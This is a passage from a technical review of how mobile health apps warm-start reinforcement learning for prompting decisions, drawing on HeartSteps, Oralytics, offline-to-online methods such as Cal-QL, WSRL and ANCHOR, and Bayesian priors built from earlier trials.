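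A large dataset can still have such gaps. In HeartSteps V1, a situation that occurs at 5% of the 7,770 decision times coincides with about 117 walking suggestions across all 37 people, or about three per person. If two such situations occur independently, their combination coincides with about six suggestions in the whole trial. A team should therefore count the records for each combination of situation and action that its algorithm will use, and include season and time since enrollment among the situations.

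### Comparing and counting people

Two populations can differ in their makeup or in how people of the same kind respond. Suppose prompts add 60 steps for people under 50 and 20 for older people. A trial with equal numbers of each finds an average effect of 40. If 80% of the new participants are older, the right average is 28, and the team can calculate it by reweighting the age groups if the earlier trial recorded age. But if the new participants respond differently from people of the same age in the earlier trial, reweighting by age won't correct for that.

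*Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention* (Chen, Shi and Pu, 2022) argues that this second kind of difference is common in healthcare, because social conditions that hospitals don't record affect both risk and response. Comparing demographics can reveal a difference in makeup before the trial, but a difference in response appears only after the new participants have received prompts. Observational data from another population may have both this problem and confounding, which *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies together.

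A small difference between the earlier data and the new setting matters most when two actions are nearly equally good. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives an example in which a slight shift changes which action is better, and an algorithm that uses the old data without adjustment performs worse than one that ignores them.

Analysts can also create a population difference by removing people. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalyzed V1 with each person as a separate environment and dropped everyone who had never interacted with the app, which left 27 of the 37 people. Gazi and colleagues advise against removing disengaged users, who may have the most to gain from a better algorithm.

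The number of people limits what a trial can support, however many records each one supplies. If $n$ people take part, their true effects have standard deviation $\tau$, and each person's estimate has error variance $v$, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+v}{n}}.$$

More days per person reduce only $v$. In a trial the size of V1, with effects that vary between people by 0.2 standard deviations of the reward, the standard error is about 0.041. Doubling the number of days lowers it to 0.037, while doubling the number of people lowers it to 0.029. An analysis that ignores differences between people would give 0.025 for the original trial, and a warm start that used this figure would give the old data too much weight.

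Dividing people into groups quickly shrinks the sample available for each one. Chen and colleagues had hospital records for about 20,000 patients, but only dozens in each class for which they wanted a separate policy.

### From HeartSteps V1 to V2

V1 passes the first check because it randomized suggestions with constant probabilities and recorded when people were unavailable. Like V2, it had five decision times a day and used steps in the next half hour as its outcome. The remaining checks reveal several mismatches, which the designers handled in different ways.

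In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao and colleagues used the variation among V1's participants, who were healthy adults in Michigan, to set the uncertainty of the starting estimates. V2 recruited people with hypertension in a new city. The variation within V1 doesn't include any difference between the two populations, so the starting uncertainty may be too small.

The wristband also changed, from Jawbone in V1 to Fitbit in V2. Liao and colleagues estimated the noise in step counts from the V1 data and kept that value fixed throughout V2, because learning it from one person's noisy steps could make the algorithm unstable. If the true noise variance in V2 were twice as large, the algorithm would give each new observation twice the weight it should.

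V1 was less than half as long as V2, so it provides no data on the later weeks, when the effect of suggestions may have fallen further. It also lacks data on heavy prompting. The dose of recent messages decays by 5% per decision time, so it settles at about 20 times the fraction of decision times with a message. V1 sent some kind of suggestion 60% of the time to people who were available, which gives an average dose of about 12, with a standard deviation of 1.6. V2's limits allow a dose of nearly 17. Doses that high would have been very rare in V1, so the model of burden has to extrapolate for the people V2 prompts most.

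Another mismatch is that V2 has a separate stream of anti-sedentary messages, which can arrive between decision times, shortly before a walking suggestion. V1 sent at most one suggestion per decision time, about two and a half hours apart, so its data include no walking suggestions sent shortly after another message. The designers counted anti-sedentary messages in the dose with the same weight as walking suggestions. They set the probability of one arriving between decision times at 0.2, based on the planned schedule of about one a day.

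V1 did not record how much people used the app. The scientific team believed that app use changes how people respond to suggestions, so they included it in V2's model. Since they had no data on its influence, they set the expected influence to zero and the uncertainty to the average for the other variables. App use therefore favors neither action at first.

### Baseline behavior and the effect of a prompt

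An earlier study can be informative about what people normally do without being informative about prompts. A simple model of the reward separates the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t\mid S_t=s,A_t=a]=\underbrace{g(s)^\top\alpha}_{\text{baseline}}+a\,\underbrace{f(s)^\top\beta}_{\text{effect of a prompt}}.$$

Here $g(s)$ and $f(s)$ are lists of variables that describe the situation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their coefficients. The baseline cancels when the algorithm compares $a=1$ with $a=0$. Years of step counts recorded without prompts can therefore predict a person's afternoon step count very well without helping the algorithm decide whether to send her a message.

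Baseline data help indirectly by explaining variation that would otherwise count as noise. If the baseline accounts for 30% of the variance in steps, estimating the effect to the same precision takes 30% fewer observations. A variable may belong in only one part of the model. In V1, steps in the previous half hour strongly predicted steps in the next half hour but did not significantly predict the effect of a suggestion, so Liao and colleagues put them only in the baseline. With 37 people, though, a real influence on the effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

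Taking the baseline from an earlier trial is also safer than taking the effect, because an error in the earlier effect estimate directly changes who gets prompted. V2's algorithm subtracts the sending probability from the action before fitting the model. The difference averages zero in every situation, so errors in the baseline don't bias the estimated effect as long as the effect part of the model is right.

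At first, Oralytics had only baseline data from its earlier study, ROBAS 2, which tracked 32 people's toothbrushing for 28 days and sent no messages. Trella and colleagues could use these data to model ordinary brushing, including the roughly 40% of sessions that people skipped, but had to ask experts for plausible message effects. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) took the prior for the baseline and the noise variance from ROBAS 2. It set the uncertainty about message effects to the average uncertainty of the baseline variables, a convention not based on evidence about messages.

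The full trial could draw on a pilot of Oralytics itself. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) lists the five expected effects in the trial's prior, and four of them are still zero. The nonzero one makes the effect of a message depend on whether the person used the app the day before.

### Published estimates and pooled data

If no suitable trial exists, or its owners can't share individual records, a team may still have summary statistics. Chen and colleagues designed a method for this case and tested it in a simulation built from hospital data. The task was to decide each week after discharge whether to follow up with a patient, for example by text message, call or home visit. The method needs only the historical patients' mean rewards and their probabilities of moving between health states, for each state, action and week. It gives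 these statistics less weight as data on the new patients accumulate. When the new patients had supplied only dozens of observations, learning from them alone produced 50% more regret than the best method.

Chen and colleagues also show why combining both groups in one regression can fail. Suppose risk rises linearly with a patient characteristic in each group, but at different rates. If the distribution of that characteristic also differs between the groups, the mix of groups changes as the characteristic increases, and the combined relationship curves. A straight-line model then fits neither group. In the case study, a wrong model of this kind worsened performance more than 40-fold.

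Their method avoids that assumption, but it requires both groups to share the same states, actions and time horizon, and the team must know an upper limit on how much the groups' rewards and transitions differ. Nobody can verify that limit until the new patients have supplied data. Many published trials also report much less than the method needs. The average gain of 59 steps in V1 gives a plausible size for the effect of a suggestion, but it doesn't help an algorithm choose between noon and evening.

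### Simulated users and expert judgment

Large behavioral datasets often lack prompts. For *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had data on 406,000 runs by more than 10,000 Dutch users of a fitness app, but no notifications and no record of occasions when people decided not to run. They combined the runs with weather records to estimate which hours and weather conditions favor running, and based the rest of their simulator on psychological theory. In the simulator, a notification brings running fully to mind, and the thought then fades by 20% per time step. The urge to run drops after a run and slowly recovers.

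The algorithm could send up to 14 notifications a week. After thousands of simulated weeks, it had learned to send them in good conditions and hold back after a run, and it outperformed both random timing and fixed notifications at noon and four o'clock. But the simulator assumed the benefit of a notification. The designers also had to impose the weekly limit themselves because simulated users never get annoyed. The running data support what the algorithm learned about weather and time of day, but the simulator can't show how large an effect a real notification would have.

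In *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to other models of the mind, such as those in which a person gathers evidence for each option until the evidence for one passes a threshold. They note that these models describe an average person by default and that a policy trained on one is only as good as the model. They recommend using models that experiments have already validated and letting the policy keep learning with real users.

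Experts can supply structure and limits. They drew ADAPT's causal diagram, chose the bounds on V2's sending probabilities, and can name moments when a prompt would be dangerous. They are less able to estimate the size of an effect, such as how much a fourth message in two days reduces the response to a fifth. Gonzalez and colleagues made few claims about effect sizes. Their priors pull all effects toward zero, and those of complicated combinations most strongly. The app then sends notifications with probability 0.8 for two months before personalizing anything, which yields roughly 16 to 32 decision times per person.

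### Language models as a source of starting data

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested whether a language model's predictions can replace data from earlier participants. They described a person's state and an action, such as a smoker with low confidence who receives feedback from a human coach, and asked the model to predict the person's effort and next state. They repeated this 500 times per action with five open-weight models and ten wordings of each prompt. They computed a policy from the answers and tested it in simulations built from participants' data in four earlier studies.

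They compared these policies with the best and worst policies according to the real data, and with a policy computed from human raters' predictions. For two studies they added a random policy and one that used only the known rules of the task, such as the penalty for repeating the same type of challenge, and no predictions about people.

| Case study | Actions | Real samples | Result for policies from language models |
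|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive strategies for quitting smoking | 5 | 2,366 | All beat the worst policy; none reached the optimal one |
| Activities for quitting smoking | 14, after grouping | 1,710 | All beat the random and known-rules policies; none reached the optimal one |
| Human feedback for quitting smoking | 2 | 2,326 | All beat the worst policy; one model matched the optimal one |
| Coping challenges for well-being | 4 | 5,199 | All beat the random policy; only one model beat the known-rules policy |

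Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, stood out in the last two rows. It matched the optimal policy only in the easiest problem, which had two actions and 12 possible states. The best models did about as well as the human raters, but between 40 and 200 real samples per action gave more accurate estimates of rewards and transitions than any model or the raters. Generating more than about 200 artificial samples per action added little. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently help. Adding five or ten real examples to the prompt generally improved predictions of the next state.

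The five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. Albers and colleagues expected little gain from better models because the best of the five already matched human raters, but a stronger model could outperform them, so the ranking may no longer hold. A more lasting limitation is that all four studies concern what to offer people. None tests whether a model can predict when people will welcome a notification, and no participant received a policy learned from a model's answers. For a prompting app, language-model samples are therefore a first guess for teams without data, to be discarded after a modest pilot.

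### Which data can justify which parts

| Available data | Parts of the algorithm they can justify | What the team still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-randomized trial with the same actions, reward and similar people | Baseline, noise, average effect, differences between people, effects in well-covered situations | Evidence on later weeks, new messages and unrecorded variables |
| Trial run by a learning algorithm, with logged probabilities | The same parts, after weighting and allowance for dependence | Data on actions the algorithm rarely chose |
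| App records with prompts but unknown probabilities | Baseline; cautious limits on the effect | Randomized data on the effect |
| Sensor records without prompts | Baseline and noise | All evidence on the effect |
| Published averages | Plausible size of the average effect | Effects by situation and a limit on population differences |
| Behavioral simulator or cognitive model | Candidate policies to test further | The real size of the effect and individual differences |
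| Expert judgment | Choice of variables, safety limits, range of plausible effects | Magnitudes and timing |
| Language-model samples | A first ranking of actions when no data exist | Real responses, from about 40 to 200 samples per action |

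## Reusing old records and a learned policy directly

The most direct warm start adds the earlier trial's records to the new algorithm's calculations and begins with the policy learned from that trial. *Effective Warm Start for the Online Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning based mHealth Intervention* (Zhu and Liao, 2017) proposed this for walking prompts, two years before Liao's team published the HeartSteps V2 algorithm. Zhu and Liao wanted to replace the usual random start, in which an app prompts with probability 0.5 for the first five or ten decision times. They too worried that poor early prompts drive users away. They added that the algorithm improves its current policy step by step, so a bad early policy can lead to a bad final one.

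### An actor-critic method with old and new records

Their algorithm is an actor-critic method, which alternates between updating an estimate of the Q-function (the critic) and updating the policy (the actor). The critic step estimates how well the current policy's actions work out, and the actor step moves the policy toward actions with higher estimated values. The two steps repeat until both the critic and the actor stop changing.

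Zhu and Liao use a linear critic, $Q(s,a)=w^\top x(s,a)$. The feature vector $x(s,a)$ contains a constant, the state variables, the action, and the action multiplied by each state variable. With three state variables, the critic has eight weights to estimate. The policy is a logistic function of the state with four parameters, $\theta$.

Each record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the critic is right, the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The error for record $i$ is therefore

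$$e_i(w)=r_i+\gamma\,y_{i+1}^\top w-x_i^\top w,$$

where $y_{i+1}$ describes the next state, averaged over the actions that the current policy might choose there. When $\gamma=0$, this is the error in an ordinary regression of rewards on states and actions. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, the critic step finds the weights that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1680}\sum_{j=1}^{1680}\bar x_j\,\bar e_j(w)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}x_i\,e_i(w)=0.$$

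The bars mark records from the earlier study, which had 40 people with 42 time points each, or 1,680 records. The second sum covers the $t$ records from the new user. The actor step then chooses the $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{1680}\sum_{j=1}^{1680}\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid\bar s_j)\,Q(\bar s_j,a)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_i)\,Q(s_i,a),$$

minus a small penalty on large parameters. This is the policy that the critic would rate best across all the situations recorded so far. Changing the policy changes $y_{i+1}$, so the algorithm has to recompute the critic after every actor step.

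The factor 1/1680 gives all the old records together the same weight as one new record. After $t$ new records, the old records' share of the total weight is $1/(t+1)$, which is 50% after one new record, 10% after nine, 3% after 30 and 2% after 50.

Even this small weight helps at the beginning, because it lets the algorithm start updating after a single decision. One record can't determine eight weights, but the old records supply information about all eight. However, the method discards most of the earlier trial's precision. If the new user responds much as the earlier ones did, an average over 1,680 records is far more reliable than nine noisy observations, yet it gets a tenth of the weight. If the earlier trial was misleading, the same rule helps, because the trial's influence fades within days. Zhu and Liao did not compare other weights. A Bayesian prior can set the weight according to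 how much people differ.

The earlier study also supplies the starting value of $\theta$, so the first decision for a new user follows the old policy instead of a coin flip. The penalty in the actor step is too small to stop the sending probability from approaching 0 or 1, so a real trial would need to clip that probability.

### What the simulation measured

Zhu and Liao tested the method on simulated users. Each prompt raises a fatigue variable that lowers later rewards. They simulated 40 people for the earlier study and 50 new ones, and compared the warm start with random starts of five and ten time points. They repeated the comparison with six discount factors from 0 to 0.95. A discount factor of 0 makes the algorithm a contextual bandit. The table shows the average reward in steps, where $T$ is the number of time points over which the algorithm learned.

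| | Random start, 5 time points | Random start, 10 time points | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discount factors, $T=30$ | 1,200.9 | 1,325.5 | 1,393.1 |
| All discount factors, $T=50$ | 1,200.0 | 1,335.2 | 1,405.0 |
| $\gamma=0$ only, $T=50$ | 1,152.6 | 1,335.8 | 1,365.2 |
| $\gamma=0.8$ only, $T=50$ | 1,263.0 | 1,333.3 | 1,501.2 |

In the text they report an average gain of 67.57 steps over the next-best method at $T=50$, but that figure matches the results for $T=30$. The gap at $T=50$ is 69.8 steps. Both gains are about 5%.

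The benefit was much larger for algorithms that look ahead. At $T=50$, the warm start beat the longer random start by 29 steps for the bandit and by 168 steps with a discount factor of 0.8. This makes sense because estimating delayed effects takes more data than estimating immediate ones. The shorter random start did badly, and another 20 time points of learning did not improve it. Five records can't determine eight weights, so its first learned policy was close to arbitrary. If that policy almost always chose the same action, the later records would have contained little evidence about the other action.

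However, these scores don't measure the first days with a user. To score a method, Zhu and Liao took the policy it had learned by the end, ran it for 5,000 time points and averaged the rewards over the last 4,000. A method could prompt badly for its first week and still score well. The simulated users also never quit, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that a warm start keeps people from abandoning the app.

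The new users also closely resembled the old ones. Both groups came from the same distribution, with a spread setting of 0.005 for coefficients that mostly lie between 0.1 and 2. The users were almost identical if that setting is a standard deviation, while their coefficients typically differed by about 0.07 if it is a variance. Either way, there was no shift between the two populations, such as the one between HeartSteps V1 and V2. Zhu and Liao also did not test the old records and the old policy separately, so it is unclear which produced the gain.

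The published equations also provide baselines for these results, if the coefficient of 800 is the overall multiplier, as the size of the rewards implies. A simulated user who never receives a prompt never tires and averages 800 × 2.00 = 1,600 steps. A user who receives prompts at random with probability 0.5 averages about 1,390, because fatigue reduces steps by more than the prompts increase them. The warm start's average of 1,393 at $T=30$ is therefore about the same as the average from random prompting throughout, and both random starts led on average to final policies worse than the random prompting they began with.

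The reason is probably noise. A prompt adds about 120 steps to the immediate reward in a typical state, while the reward's random variation has a standard deviation of 800. After 30 records, the standard error of the estimated effect is nearly 300 steps. The 1,680 old records could have reduced that error to about 40 steps if each had counted fully, which would have been reasonable for users this similar. The experiment shows that a warm start can beat a random start when the old and new users match, but counting the whole earlier trial as one record was probably too cautious here.

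### Larger models and stored data

Most later research on direct reuse concerns offline-to-online learning with neural networks as actor and critic. Researchers test these methods mainly on simulated robots that walk, cross mazes or handle objects. Methods published from 2020 to 2024 established the main options, which differ in where the first policy comes from and how long the old records stay in use.

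*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) fine-tunes a pretrained policy. A critic trained on stored data can badly overrate actions missing from those data, because the data contain no outcomes to correct the estimate. Earlier methods addressed this by forcing the policy to stay close to a model of the old behaviour. This worked before deployment, but the model fitted poorly once new data arrived, and the policy then improved very slowly. AWAC instead trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(A(s,a)/\lambda)$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better the critic rates the action than the policy's average choice in that state, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour better actions. Actions absent from the data get no weight, so the policy stays near the recorded behaviour without a separate model of it. Training continues with the same rule as new records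 are added to the old ones.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, skipped pretraining. Throughout learning, their method, RLPD, draws half of every training batch from stored records and the rest from new ones, whereas Zhu and Liao's rule would reduce the old data's share to 3% after 30 decisions. RLPD also uses layer normalization, which rescales signals inside the network and thereby limits the value it can assign to an unfamiliar action. On some benchmarks, RLPD performed 2.5 times as well as earlier methods. In a prompting trial, it would learn faster than an algorithm without stored data, but the first participants would still receive arbitrary prompts because RLPD starts from a randomly initialized policy.

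### Why performance can drop when learning begins

A pretrained policy avoids arbitrary first actions, but its performance often drops as soon as online learning starts. In 2020, Nair and colleagues pretrained a policy for a simulated running robot by imitation on 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs, then continued training with a standard actor-critic algorithm. Performance fell at first, and the robot then learned about as slowly as one without pretraining.

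Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, identified deliberate pessimism as one cause. Many methods for stored data lower the estimated value of poorly supported actions so that the policy avoids them. The estimates can fall far below what any real policy would earn. Suppose an app's starting policy would truly yield 1,000 future steps from some situation, but the pessimistic critic estimates 300. The app tries an alternative, and the new data indicate 500. The algorithm switches to the alternative because 500 is higher than 300, even though the alternative is only half as good as the current policy. Performance recovers only after enough new data have corrected the scale of the estimates.

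Their remedy is to keep the estimates above a realistic floor. A critic is calibrated with respect to a reference policy $\mu$ if, in every recorded state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\ge V^\mu(s),$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of following $\mu$ from that state. The reference is usually the policy that produced the old data, whose value the team can estimate from the recorded rewards. In the code, the change takes one line. The part of the training objective that pushes $Q(s,a)$ down uses $\max(Q(s,a),V^\mu(s))$ instead, so the pressure stops at the floor. If the old policy was worth 700 steps in the example, the estimate would stay at 700 or above and the alternative worth 500 would no longer look attractive. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on nine of 11 benchmark tasks.

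Nakamoto and colleagues kept using the old data during online learning. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied what happens without the old data. This matters for health teams, who may have permission to reuse a policy but not participants' records. Zhou and colleagues distinguish unlearning, an initial drop in performance that may reverse, from forgetting, damage so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible. On a simulated kitchen task, two standard methods fell to almost no successes and never recovered. Cal-QL also dropped, then recovered but barely exceeded its starting level.

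Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to how a critic learns from its own estimates. To value an action, the critic adds the observed reward to its estimate for the next state and action. Early in deployment, many of those next steps are unfamiliar, and pessimistic training has given them very low values. These low values feed into the estimates for situations the policy visits, and then into those for earlier situations. They call this a "downward spiral". By the time the critic recovers, the policy has changed for the worse. The critic's errors on new data stay small throughout, so a team that checked only recent prediction errors could miss the problem.

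Their own method, WSRL, runs the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps, then updates it with an ordinary algorithm without pessimism. The critic uses the warm-up data to learn the policy's actual returns in the new setting. In a test with a real robot arm, the pretrained policy inserted a peg correctly in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of online training, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. A system built on RLPD, with the same stored data but no pretrained policy, had no successes after 50 minutes. WSRL's performance still dropped at first on some simulated tasks, but it recovered quickly.

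| Method | Source of the first actions | Old records during online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Liao | Earlier policy | Kept, with a share of $1/(t+1)$ |
| AWAC | Pretrained policy | Kept, with a share that falls as new records arrive |
| RLPD | Randomly initialized policy | Half of every batch |
| Cal-QL | Pretrained policy with a calibrated critic | Mixed with new records in a set proportion |
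| WSRL | Pretrained policy, unchanged during warm-up | Discarded |

### Work since 2025 on preventing the drop

Newer studies confirm that the drop is common but disagree about how to fix it. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated hopping robot's performance fell drastically at the start of fine-tuning but exceeded its initial level by the end of a million steps. The study also found that Cal-QL led to worse final policies than two alternatives in every environment tested, so Cal-QL's good results in 2023 don't carry over to every way of combining stored and new data.

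Evidence on warm-up periods is mixed. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), a warm-up that collected data with the unchanged policy made learning more stable on a four-legged robot and a race car, but a robot arm learned well without it. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested adding exploration to the warm-up. Exploration lowered performance during the warm-up, by an amount that varied with the task, and the added data were less useful for anchoring the critic than data from the original policy alone. A prompting trial can't completely avoid exploration during the warm-up, because it has to keep randomizing.

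Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, found that no warm-up length reliably prevented a collapse across their tasks. They disagree with Zhou and colleagues partly because the two teams defined success differently. Zhou and colleagues emphasized quick recovery and final performance, while Cho and colleagues measured how far performance fell within the first 100,000 steps. The depth of the fall matters more for an app whose users can leave. Cho and colleagues also tried to keep the critic close to its pretrained version. This slowed changes in its estimates, but performance still collapsed, which suggested that they also needed to restrain the policy.

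ANCHOR therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from its pretrained version, $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with a weight $\beta_t$ that falls steadily to zero:

$$\beta_t=\beta_0\max\left(1-\frac{t}{T_{\text{KL}}},\,0\right).$$

For a choice between prompt and no prompt, the best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

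$$\frac{\pi_t(1\mid s)}{\pi_t(0\mid s)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{off}}(1\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{off}}(0\mid s)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_t(s,1)-Q_t(s,0)}{\beta_t}\right).$$

Suppose that the old policy prompts with probability 0.7 in some situation, and that early data lead the critic to estimate the value of prompting as 0.5 lower than that of silence. With $\beta_t=2$, the probability falls only to 0.65. With $\beta_t=0.2$, it falls to 0.16. The same evidence therefore has little effect in the first days, when it may be noise, and a large effect later, when $\beta_t$ is smaller. As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 0 or 1, so a health trial would still need to clip it.

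On six simulated tasks, ANCHOR had much smaller early drops than methods without the penalty and the best average final success rate. A version that kept the penalty at full strength also avoided the collapse, but it sometimes improved less afterwards. Removing the penalty led to a much deeper fall when the pretrained policy started with a high success rate, but made less difference when it started with a low one. The mathematical analysis by Cho and colleagues explains why the penalty should be temporary. Staying near the old policy for $T_1$ decisions loses about $T_1$ times that policy's shortfall per decision relative to the best policy. If the shortfall is 10 steps per decision, two weeks at five decisions a day lose about 700 steps. That loss may be acceptable if it avoids a collapse, but holding the policy there for a year would lose over 18,000 steps.

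Other researchers protect different parts of the pretrained system. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second critic for the online period and trains it on the pretrained policy before fine-tuning begins, so that its untrained estimates don't degrade the policy. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, studied policies that include a model of the old behaviour. If this model is still trained once the old data are gone, it learns to imitate the algorithm's own recent actions, so the range of actions narrows and the critic is no longer given useful alternatives. Freezing the model at the end of pretraining substantially improved learning. In a prompting app, a similar loop could begin if a few early failures made the policy prompt less in the evening and the behaviour model then learned to imitate that.

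### Keeping the policy or keeping the records

A team that has both a pretrained policy and the records it was trained on must decide which to rely on during fine-tuning. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the policy's performance with the average reward in the records. If the policy performs better, fine-tuning should preserve it, for example with a warm-up period. If it performs worse, fine-tuning should keep using the records. If the two are about equal, either approach should work.

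They tested this rule in 63 combinations of task, data and pretraining method. It predicted the result correctly in 45 and was completely wrong in three. It was right in 43 of the 55 cases where the policy and the data clearly differed in quality, but in only two of the eight where they were about equal.

For a micro-randomized trial, the rule would usually favor the policy, because the stored rewards come from prompts sent at random and a policy learned from them should do better than chance. Li and colleagues could measure the pretrained policy's reward in the simulator before choosing, but a health team has to estimate it from old data. Whatever makes the policy unreliable, such as a change in population, may also make that estimate wrong.

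That kind of change also affects how cautious the pretrained policy should be. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies that pursue high predicted rewards with policies that avoid uncertain predictions. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on unchanged tasks, the pessimistic policies reached an average score of 86 and the optimistic ones 57. When the researchers altered gravity, noise and rewards, the pessimistic policies scored 34 and the optimistic ones 68. A new health trial nearly always differs from the last one, so a policy that avoids everything uncertain may adapt poorly. But an optimistic policy tries prompts with uncertain effects, and participants receive the ones that turn out badly.

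HiP3, the method proposed in that study, keeps several policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them as it learns. Its performance still dropped early on. Across 24 runs, it took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and the slowest run took 38,000. The researchers suggest keeping the original policy as a fallback or delaying large updates.

### From robot steps to participants

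One participant can't provide nearly this much data. At five decisions a day, WSRL's warm-up of 5,000 steps would take one person 1,000 days, and HiP3's median recovery would take 2,400. An algorithm that pools data from 100 participants could collect as many decisions in 10 and 24 days. Even these figures are optimistic for a health trial, because people respond far less predictably than simulated robots and may delete an app that performs badly for 24 days.

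Gazi and colleagues write that most offline-to-online methods have been validated only in simulated robot control, but they also cite two industrial deployments with evidence of benefits. They find little systematic knowledge of how the methods perform when the new setting differs from the old one, and they call for benchmarks with the sparse data and changing behaviour typical of health applications. The robot studies therefore support some general precautions, such as changing the policy slowly at first and keeping the old one available, but a health team can't use them to determine how long the slow period should last.

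The planned ADAPT trial uses a much smaller model. Liu and colleagues fit a linear Q-function to data from the earlier micro-randomized trial and use the resulting estimates and their uncertainty as each participant's starting point. The algorithm keeps many randomized versions of this Q-function. Before clipping, the probability of sending a suggestion is the share of versions that favor it, so it is 0.6 if 60 of 100 do. The app updates the versions weekly with the participant's own data. It doesn't need to replay the old records because the starting estimates and their uncertainty already summarize them. Every update includes this summary, so a few bad days can't erase it as they might in a neural network trained only on new data.

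## Turning an earlier trial into a prior distribution

ADAPT uses estimates from its earlier trial and their uncertainty, but not the trial's records. HeartSteps V2, Oralytics and the cannabis app MiWaves do this with a prior distribution. For each coefficient in the reward model, the team chooses a mean, which is its best guess before the new trial, and a standard deviation, which expresses how far the true value may be from that guess. The means determine which actions the algorithm is more likely to choose at first, and the standard deviations determine how much evidence it takes to change that. The standard deviations are harder to choose, because an old trial can measure the average effect of a prompt precisely even when people differ widely from that average.

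### The HeartSteps V2 recipe

V2's algorithm learned separately for each participant, so its prior had to describe one new person instead of the average of many. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao and colleagues took the means from V1's participants as a group and the standard deviations from the differences between them:

1. They fitted one regression to the data of all 37 participants, using a method (generalized estimating equations) that allows for correlation between one person's observations.
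2. They fitted a separate regression for each participant, which gave 37 personal estimates of every coefficient.
3. If a coefficient was statistically significant in the group regression, they used the group estimate as its prior mean and the standard deviation of the 37 personal estimates as its prior standard deviation.
4. If a coefficient was not significant, they set its prior mean to zero and used half the standard deviation of the personal estimates.
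5. They treated the coefficients as independent of one another.

App use had no V1 data, so it got a mean of zero and an average standard deviation.

The personal estimates in step 3 vary more than the true effects do, because each estimate also contains noise. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 across people, measured in standard deviations of the reward. An estimate from one person's 210 decision times in V1 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the 37 estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.25. A prior with that spread has 64% of the weight it would have with the true spread of 0.2. This error is cautious because it lets a new participant's data outweigh the prior sooner.

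Step 4 has the opposite effect. A prior's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so halving the standard deviation makes the weight four times as large. Liao and colleagues wanted these coefficients to have little influence unless a participant's own data gave strong evidence for them. The rule can't distinguish an effect that is truly near zero from one that V1 was too small to detect. In the second case, though, the personal estimates are usually scattered, so the prior stays fairly wide even with half their standard deviation.

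The fixed noise variance came from the residuals of the group regression, which are the differences between actual and predicted rewards. These residuals also include lasting differences between people, such as one person walking more than another. The variance is therefore probably a little too high for any single participant, which slows learning slightly.

### The nightly update

V2's algorithm models the reward at an available decision time as

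$$R_t=g(S_t)^\top\alpha+(A_t-\pi_t)\,f(S_t)^\top\beta+\pi_t\,f(S_t)^\top\delta+\text{noise},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability with which the app chose to send. The coefficients $\beta$ describe the effect of a suggestion. If the model were exactly right, $\delta$ would equal $\beta$, so the designers gave both the same prior. In their experiments, including the term with $\delta$ made the estimated effects less noisy.

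Let $\phi_t$ be the list of all the variables that multiply coefficients in this equation, and let $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ be the prior means and variances. Each night, the algorithm computes

$$\Sigma=\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t\phi_t\phi_t^\top\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu=\Sigma\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t\phi_tR_t\Big).$$

The sums cover all of the person's available decision times so far. The first formula adds the information in the data to the information in the prior, where information is the inverse of variance. The second formula averages the prior means and the person's own results, weighting each by its information. The prior stays in the calculation throughout the trial, but its relative weight falls as data accumulate.

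For a single effect with prior mean $m_0$ and prior standard deviation $\tau_0$, the update reduces to

$$\text{posterior mean}=\frac{m_0/\tau_0^2+I\,b}{1/\tau_0^2+I},\qquad I=\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $b$ is the estimate from the person's own data, $n$ is the number of decisions and $p$ is the share of those decisions with a prompt.

### A worked example

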